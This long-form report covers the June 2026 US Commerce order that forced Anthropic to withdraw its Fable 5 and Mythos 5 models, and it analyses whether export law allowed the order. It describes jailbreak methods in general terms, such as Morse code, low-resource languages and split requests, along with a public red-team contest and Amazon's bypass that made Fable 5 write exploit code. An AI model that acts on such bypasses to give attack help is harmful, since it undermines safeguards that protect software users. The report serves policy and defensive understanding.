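# A government "kill switch" for commercial AI: state power to withdraw the most capable models from the market

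## What is a government "kill switch" for AI, and what can it switch off?

A government "kill switch" for AI is a state's power to take an AI model that people already use off the market. In practice, the switch is a legal order. An official sends a company a letter, and the company's own engineers cut off the users. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein used the phrase in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models would stay available.

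An order of this kind works because the company obeys it to avoid punishment. The June letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The switch therefore depends on the state's ability to enforce such penalties, which is much greater against a firm with offices, staff and bank accounts in the country than against one with none.

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Whether a government order can make one unavailable depends mostly on where its weights are.

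### Weights, and who has them

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Anyone with the weights, the model's design and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, which receive a user's question over the internet, compute a reply and send it back. Other companies' software can also send questions, through a channel called an API. Users don't receive the model itself in either case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a Fable user never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The provider can therefore withdraw a hosted model by no longer answering questions, and it can restore service when the order ends because it still has the weights. In the meantime, every product that other firms have built on the model stops working or needs a substitute.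 The law firm Steptoe concluded from this that nothing critical should depend on a single model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. (Many people call such models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers keep back the training data and code.) *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says these models have "no undo button". The websites that distribute them can delete their copies, which is a real barrier to casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but a determined user can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. A hosted model could become just as hard to withdraw if its weights were stolen, though the report identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

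A government could also restrict a model without shutting it down completely. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts restrictions on models already in use into five kinds. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, disable some of its features, forbid some uses, or shut the model down, which can include destroying it. The paper was written for developers acting on their own judgment, and it sets open-source models aside because such restrictions are "largely unenforceable" there. But a government could order any of the five. The June order nominally required a block on one group of users, but it led to a full shutdown because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell who belonged to that group.

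### Safeguards and jailbreaks

For this report, the main reason a state might want to withdraw a model is that a model good at ordinary work may also be good at dangerous work. For example, a model that finds software flaws for programmers to fix can also find them for attackers to exploit.

Developers use safeguards to limit misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Each safeguard misses some misuse, so developers combine several, an approach known as defense in depth.

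A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. The *International AI Safety Report* describes some very simple ones, such as writing a harmful request in Morse code, writing it in a language that was scarce in the training data, like Swahili, or splitting it into innocent-looking questions spread over separate conversations. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones. Users of an open-weight model don't need jailbreaks, because they can train the model to stop refusing.

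Jailbreaks also vary widely in what they let people do. Anthropic distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, from a narrow one, which gets some information out of the model in specific circumstances. It suspects that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this point on the day it lost two products, but the *International AI Safety Report*, published four months earlier, also found that developers could not fully prevent even well-known harmful behavior. If that is right, every model on sale has been jailbroken or soon will be, so a jailbreak alone can't be a sufficient reason to withdraw one. Officials need to assess what the jailbreak lets people do and whether they could do it anyway with another model.

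### Export control, step by step

The June order used export control law, which is meant to keep militarily useful goods and knowledge from foreigners who should not have them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, runs these controls for civilian technology. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

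The process starts with an item, which can be a physical good, software or "technology" (roughly, the know-how for making or using something). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the reach of the rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover nearly everything located in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world, but not published information or published software. A covered item needs a license, which is the government's permission for a particular transaction, only if a further rule requires one because the item is on a control list or because the buyer or intended use raises concern. A January 2025 rule put model weights on that list, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)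 describes a policy of not enforcing it.

Next comes an event that triggers the requirement. Suppose a company in Texas makes a controlled machine:

- Shipping the machine to Germany is an export.
- Sending it on from Germany to India is a reexport.
- Passing it from one German firm to another is an in-country transfer.
- Showing its confidential design to a French visitor in Texas is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to France.

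A deemed export is unusual because nothing leaves the country. The rule is based on the idea that people carry knowledge with them. It covers the release of technology or source code (the instructions that programmers write) but expressly excludes object code, the form in which a computer runs a program.

An is-informed letter is a private notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that one company now needs a license for the transactions the letter describes. Export control rules, by contrast, are usually public and apply to everyone. The law firm Venable (2024) explains that each letter sets its own scope and its own policy for reviewing applications, and that a recipient that proceeds without a license violates the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A letter can cover items that were previously uncontrolled. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported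 that BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before it issued its public rule on chip exports to China. The June order was an is-informed letter and applied "until further notice".

A Canadian engineer who lives in San Jose on a work visa and uses a hosted model to check code is a foreign national for export purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* count students, tourists and businesspeople as foreign nationals, but exempt people with green cards, US citizenship or protected status such as asylum. Under the ordinary rules, the engineer's status might not matter much, because the Bureau requires a license for a deemed export only where shipping the same thing to the person's own country would need one. A control aimed at China would therefore not affect a Canadian.

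The June order had no such filter. It required a license for every foreign national, Canadians as much as Russians. On the Commerce Department's reading, giving the engineer access to the model from a desk in California was an export to Canada. Lawyers dispute that reading, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model. The license requirement applied at once, and Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so blocking every foreign national meant shutting the model down worldwide, including for Americans. A provider that checked passports could have complied with the same order and kept its American customers.

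### Four ways to cut off a market

Export control is one of several tools that a state can use against a model, and the others have different triggers and different victims.

Export controls restrict who can receive a technology, with the aim of keeping it from foreign adversaries. They do not formally restrict sales to citizens, so a domestic shutdown is a side effect. This makes them an awkward tool for dangers that don't involve foreigners, such as a model that harms its domestic users.

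Product-safety withdrawal depends on the product itself, as when a regulator takes a faulty car or medicine off sale. The European Union's AI Act includes such a power. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it "where necessary and appropriate", regardless of anyone's nationality. Oddly, the article ties a request for risk-reducing measures to a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, following an evaluation, but does not repeat that condition for withdrawal, the harsher step.

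A government can exclude a model from its own purchasing, and may discourage its contractors from buying it too, but the model stays on sale to everyone else. Exclusion is therefore almost useless for keeping a dangerous model from the public, though it may be a rather effective way to hurt the company that sells it. In February 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June.

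The last tool is a request backed by an explicit or implied threat. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable or pull the model, and issued the export order after the company refused. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI did so at the government's request. Nobody has reported a threat, but the June order made one unnecessary. A request is quick and flexible, and a government can make one without stating a legal basis. It is also hard to challenge, because a company that agreed has no order to contest in court.

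### Withdrawal and pre-release approval

OpenAI's limited launch was an example of pre-release approval, where a government must agree, by law or in practice, before a model comes out. It was not a withdrawal, because the public did not yet have the model.

Withdrawal takes a model away from customers who have come to depend on it, and they notice immediately. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it recalled. Approval delays a model that nobody relies on yet. That makes it less disruptive, but also easier to abuse without attracting attention, because few people complain about losing a model they have never used.

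Before a model is released, officials have only test results to go on. O'Brien and colleagues argue that these will sometimes mislead, because tests miss things and people learn to get more out of a model after it is on sale, for instance by connecting it to other software. So a state that approves models in advance may still want a way to withdraw them later. For open-weight models, approval before release matters more than the power to withdraw, because an order can't reach every copy after release.

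The legal difference between requiring a license and ordering a withdrawal can be small. The June order required a license for models already on sale rather than banning them outright, but Anthropic had no license, so the requirement worked as a withdrawal. Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, which meant the government was deciding which individual organizations could use a commercial product.

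The remaining questions are whether a state should have the power to withdraw a frontier model and, if so, what form that power should take. The parties to the June dispute are closer on the first question than they might appear. In its statement protesting the order, Anthropic wrote that government should be able "to block unsafe deployments" under a transparent statutory process. Most of the disagreement is about the form: who decides and on what evidence, whether users lose the whole model or only its riskiest functions, how long an order lasts, and where a company can contest it. Someone can support the power and still think a private letter with no end date is a bad way to use it.

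## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an order by letter. Because of it, the company switched off both models worldwide by about 10 p.m. Lutnick allowed a list of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the order on June 30. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

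Nobody disputes those dates, but the two sides disagree about what they said to each other on the Friday and whether the original problem was serious.

### One model sold as two

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic rates the model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for organizations that use the model to find and patch such flaws. About 200 firms, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, had access to Mythos in early June, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

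Fable 5 was for everyone else. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange with it and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. This annoyed users but left a wide margin between what the model would do and what would be dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

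Anthropic didn't claim that these defenses were perfect. Before the launch, it ran a public contest that drew about 100,000 attempts to get past the safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two narrow ones worked on simpler tasks, SC Media reported. An administration official later held this openness against the company, complaining in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

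It is less clear whether the government had agreed to the launch. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the company had received approval to deploy Fable 5. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told officials the planned date several times and they hadn't objected. This weaker claim seems safer to rely on, because officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the president's June 2 executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and it would be strange for them to say that about a launch they had expressly approved.

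### Trouble before the launch

Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had first shared a version of it in April with 12 American technology and financial firms, then with about 40 more. Several weeks before the June order, it gave the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, that would also get access. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more names. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites The Washington Post for these last details. The Post also reported that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some news accounts named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

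Axios reported that the White House threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode a couple of weeks before it used them. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut the firm off without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. So officials already had export controls in mind when a new problem turned up.

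The day after the order, Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the order. The Verge concluded that the story was a confused version of the earlier telecoms episode, according to the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. That seems the most likely explanation, although the earlier suspicion could still have made officials quicker to act on a new one.

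### Amazon's report

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, and then Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the government. According to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction, Jassy mentioned it on Thursday, June 11, during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Other outlets dated Jassy's conversation to Friday. The Financial Times reported that he had raised only broad concerns about such models, which could be the second part of the same conversation.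 At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios.

Reporters have not established why Amazon was testing Fable 5. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. If so, Amazon was responding to officials who were already looking for weaknesses, and the popular story that an investor informed on the company it had backed is a little unfair.

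Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls as head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later played down Amazon's part. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July. He said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, was the unit that assessed models. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review for a letter of this kind.

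### The Friday

Officials say they started early on June 12 and spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Anthropic left them up, and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Early accounts were somewhat unclear about the order and its deadline. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that there was a written order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Bloomberg and Reuters each saw a copy. The 90-minute deadline was given in the phone call, though some later accounts attribute it to the letter. The letter's license requirement took effect immediately, but Anthropic took about four and a half hours to comply.

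Lutnick's letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, required the company to apply for an individual license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter explained how to apply and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company could not let some of its staff use the models they worked on.

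Two news agencies saw the letter. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported that he feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. These reports are compatible because the export rules he cited concern military intelligence, and he invoked that risk in general terms without setting out the facts behind it. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics, and it described the concern about a jailbreak only as its own understanding.

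Lutnick apparently intended the worldwide shutdown, although on paper it was only a side effect of Anthropic's inability to check its users' nationality in real time. When Amodei told him that evening that "we can't have the model out", Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to people familiar with the call cited in a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. If the quotation is accurate, the government chose an export control to get a general withdrawal.

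The order's inclusion of Mythos 5 is harder to explain. Amazon's bypass got around Fable 5's extra safeguards, and the selected organizations that already had Mythos 5 were supposed to have its hacking abilities. thezvi argues that there was no reason to take it from them, even if the bypass was real. The best available reason is the older worry about which foreign organizations had Mythos, but that doesn't explain why Lutnick's order also cut off the American ones.

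### Did Anthropic refuse?

David Sacks gave the government's side in a post on X on the Saturday. He said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had dismissed it as no serious risk. He claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model, and said that the administration had acted "reluctantly". He accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", and denied that the order had anything to do with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

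Other officials were angrier. One senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, quotes a Politico passage in which sources called the controls a last resort "after begging them for hours".

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. It called the order a misunderstanding. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the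 issue.

Sacks is right about withdrawal. Both sides agree that officials told Anthropic to take the models down, and it did not do so until the letter came. It is much less clear whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic's position "at the outset" was that it would do nothing, so it may have changed its mind later. If the 90-minute deadline is accurate, there was hardly time for a proper repair, since the one Anthropic later built took up to two and a half weeks. By Friday afternoon, withdrawing the models was probably the only practical way to meet the demand to "fix it or pull it".

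Anthropic's complaint that officials told it almost nothing is also only partly convincing. It may not have known the government's reasoning, but it knew about the bypass from Amazon, and by the time it published its statement it had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Even thezvi, who thinks the government's technical case was nonsense, argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it made its objections. Taking the model offline voluntarily for a few days would have been embarrassing but might have prevented the order, though this is uncertain because some officials had long been pressing for export controls.

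### How serious was the bypass?

At least one outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, checked Anthropic's description against a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic had shared with her privately. She wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. In her view, the model had given only the kind of help that people defending software need. She called the order "heavy-handed and hasty".

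More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The group, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, argued that other leading models had the same issue, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Their signatures shouldn't count as 80 separate checks, because Moussouris, one of the signatories, believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

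Anthropic then ran a comparison and reported on June 30 that many less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also tested eight models on the one flaw that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The eight were those three, GPT-5.4 and four other Claude models, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5.

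Anthropic ran this test itself and had a large stake in the result. But it named the models, and Amazon and the government both had the report, so either could have checked. Moussouris's reading also supports the same conclusion. A company source told Reuters that the flaws had already been patched (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). It seems fairly safe to conclude that the examples in Amazon's report were not dangerous.

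A defender of the order could accept all of that and still be worried. On this view, even if the bypass had done little harm so far, Amazon had shown that Fable 5's safeguards had a gap, and somebody else might get something worse through it. thezvi presents this argument and rejects it, but also proposes a way to test it. People would use Fable 5 and the bypass to attack real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that weaker models could not. If they did better than people using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the result would support the officials' concern.

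Anthropic says that the bypass exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. But the tests it describes use the flaws in Amazon's report, which weaker models could already find, so they can't fully answer the bear argument. According to S&P Global's account of the hearing, Kessler didn't offer the House committee any results from the government's own evaluation either. The public evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, favors the company.

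### The new filter

Anthropic said in June that the potential jailbreaks it had seen were benign or minor, but it still worked with the government on a fix and trained a new classifier. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only this technique and doesn't measure how many other bypasses exist.

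Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and said it would refine the classifier over the following weeks. Moussouris had predicted something like this in June, when she wrote that any attempt to fix the behavior would only weaken the model for defenders.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws and produced the same attack demonstration. If that comparison is sound, the classifier sends blocked requests to a model that can do much the same thing. The classifier adds real protection only if the bypass could have unlocked something that Opus 4.8 cannot do, and nobody has publicly settled whether it could.

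Anthropic wrote in its post that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Some later accounts present this company claim as the government's independent verdict. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the testimony of Kessler, who named CAISI as the place where the government assesses such risks, because CAISI's researchers apparently thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order. They may have reached that view only after June 12, or they may have judged the safeguards strong overall while other officials cared about a single gap.

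### The return of Mythos 5

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz, the talks went better once Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, took a leading role and Amodei stepped back, which reduced friction.

In a June 26 letter to Brown, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give the model to organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees, but everyone else still had no access. Semafor reported that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

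The letter changed nothing for Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, oddly came back first. This was probably because officials could review a list of Mythos 5's users and decide which ones they trusted, whereas Fable 5 was meant for anyone with an account. Vetting users makes sense as a way to control who gets a dangerous tool, but it has little to do with the bypass that had prompted the government to act.

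Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed, and he could alter the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The Commerce Secretary could therefore end an approved organization's access to the model whenever he chose.

### The terms of June 30

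Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In posts on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands and said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

In his letter to the company, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. The promise about future models went well beyond the dispute that the letter was meant to end.

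Anthropic published a more detailed set of commitments the same day:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release, and assign technical staff to help them.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. Officials will also see its reports on threats before publication.
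- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Separately, it began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Lutnick wrote in his letter that the Commerce Department could consider reimposing a license requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), points out that the specific terms of those commitments remain undisclosed. An outsider can't tell, for example, whether reporting a jailbreak late would count as a breach. The letter also sets no criteria for bringing the controls back, and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The government is in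 a somewhat stronger position than it was on June 11, because it can now accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise as well as of selling a risky model.

Fable 5 came back on July 1 for users worldwide on Anthropic's own services, and was due to follow on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms. Access to Mythos 5 widened more slowly. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give it to anyone, but said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to other partners in the US and abroad.

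In a September interview, Lutnick was asked whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he replied. "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

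## Did the law allow the June order?

The law probably did not allow all of the June order. The Commerce Department has a good claim to control who receives a copy of Claude Mythos 5's weights, and a reasonable claim to control replies that would help a foreign military break into computers. It has a much weaker claim to stop a Canadian from asking Fable 5 about a spreadsheet, which the June order also did. No court has ruled on the question. A challenger with the better reading of the law might still have lost, because Congress has left judges little room to review export controls.

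### Two grounds with opposite weaknesses

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which deals with "emerging and foundational technologies". The text on FindLaw directs the Commerce Secretary to set "appropriate controls" on the export of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". These can include "interim controls", such as "informing a person that a license is required for export", which is a fair description of an is-informed letter.

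The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets officials tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)". They can do so only if they see an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in a "military-intelligence end use" in a listed country, or a similar risk involving that country's military intelligence service, "wherever located". The rule names such services in ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

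Section 4817 isn't limited to particular countries, but it applies only to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process. Section 744.22 requires no such process, but it concerns the military intelligence services of a few hostile states. Lutnick needed to act quickly and without being limited to those states, and it is doubtful that he could combine the two sections to do so.

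### Is a model "technology"?

Export law defines technology in relation to other items. ECRA's definition, as Mayer Brown quotes it, covers information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item; the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". A blueprint qualifies because someone needs it to build the machine. Lutnick's letter did not name any item whose development, production or use requires Fable or Mythos. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, so it was not written with chatbots in mind.

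Weights are the easiest case. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and there is some precedent for controlling them. The Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule briefly put them on the control list, though it did not settle whether a model, as distinct from its weights, was technology.

When the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, the Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as Just Security notes. The rule covered only model weights, which Fable's users never receive, so it is mainly useful as a comparison. Thirteen months after abandoning it, the administration claimed a broader power in a private letter.

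The government's best reply is that section 744.22(b) covers "any item subject to the EAR", which includes software as well as technology. A model running on a server is at least software, so Commerce can rely on that section without the argument about technology.

But this reply makes it harder for Commerce to reach foreigners inside the United States. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, so if Fable is just running software, letting a Canadian use it in San Jose isn't a deemed export to Canada. To cover such users, Commerce has to say that the model is technology, or at least that using it reveals technology. It has to say the same to use section 4817, which covers only technology.

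Critics of the order make two other arguments on this point, and both seem weaker. Harvard Law Review suggests that Fable might fall under the EAR's exclusion for published software because so many people had access to it. But users could only get Fable's answers and couldn't download the model. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the critics' best point, that using a model doesn't give the user a copy of it.

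The other argument relies on an exemption for "informational materials", such as publications, in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute behind US sanctions. The EAR themselves lack this limit, as the Harvard essay says, but section 4817(b)(4)(A) bars the Secretary from using section 4817(b) to control anything "described in section 1702(b)", which contains the exemption. So the exemption limits one of Lutnick's two grounds. It may not help Fable's users much, because the essay describes it as protecting *preexisting* materials, and a chatbot's reply doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. Free-speech claims of this kind are probably stronger for weights that a developer has already published.

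### Is using a model an export?

The order's biggest legal problem is that it covers transfers of the model, and using the model remotely doesn't transfer it. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, from Cyber Security News, lists the transactions that Lutnick's letter covered: sending the model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, passing it on within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable about a bug, Fable sends back text, and the model itself stays where it is.

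Commerce clearly meant to cover the use of hosted models anyway. On June 26, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Those employees used a hosted model and had no copy of it, so they would have needed an exemption only if using the model counted as an export.

The Department had taken a different view for years. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answers companies' questions about the rules in advisory opinions. Three of these concern cloud computing, in which customers use a provider's computers over the internet.

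In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the customer exported the results, the provider was not the exporter. The provider also had no duty to ask customers their nationality. Anthropic shut down two models in June largely because it had never collected that information.

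Under the second opinion, from January 2011, a cloud provider does not make a deemed export merely because its foreign IT staff may see controlled data that a customer has stored (Nixon Peabody, 2011).

The third opinion is closest to the June dispute. A company asked about an online store where foreign customers would use software on a US server without downloading it. The Bureau replied in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that "there is no export of software", so it saw no basis for requiring a license even when foreign governments used certain restricted encryption programs this way. DeButts (2014) wrote that this "completes the picture" of how companies could legally offer software from the cloud without export licenses. Mayer Brown says all three opinions are still on the BIS website and that companies have relied on them widely.

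Commerce can reply that advisory opinions are not regulations, and that the 2009 one warns that any deviation from the facts in the request might change the result. Nixon Peabody noted at the time that the first two opinions covered only "a limited range of scenarios". The provider in the 2009 opinion also rented out raw computing power and couldn't see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model's skills as well as the computing power.

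The most useful part of the 2014 opinion for the government is its qualification that "there may be export of technology in this context". If Fable writes working attack code for a user in Moscow, the model stays in the United States but the code goes to Russia, and the code could be "information necessary" for using a hacking tool that the EAR control. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers such outputs. I find this the most convincing version of the government's case, but it applies only to some replies. Lutnick's letter imposed a license requirement on the models themselves and didn't identify any dangerous category of output.

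Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of doing this. If enough answers effectively give a rival a copy of the model, then perhaps giving foreigners access to it is equivalent to giving them the technology.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay has two good replies. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, even though people can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with a lot of effort. Distillation is a decent reason to look for accounts that send millions of questions, but it doesn't make one question from Toronto an export.

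Commerce had a tool that avoids this problem. The 2009 opinion says that section 744.6, a separate rule, can restrict services that are not exports if a US person knows they will directly assist certain weapons programs. ECRA also calls for controls on what Americans do in connection with "foreign military intelligence services", and the Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules in 2021 to implement this. A letter based on this power could have barred Anthropic from serving Russian military intelligence without treating a chatbot's reply as an export. But nearly all of Anthropic's customers would have kept their access, and Lutnick apparently wanted the models offline.

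### The bill to close the "loophole"

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend ECRA to remote access and let Commerce require licenses for it. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location, where this poses a serious national security risk.

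Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power, since the House would have had little need to grant a power that already existed. The bill's supporters also described it as filling a gap. On June 25, 2026, the advocacy group FDD Action said in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that the bill "closes a dangerous loophole" in export control law. If so, the loophole was already there on June 12.

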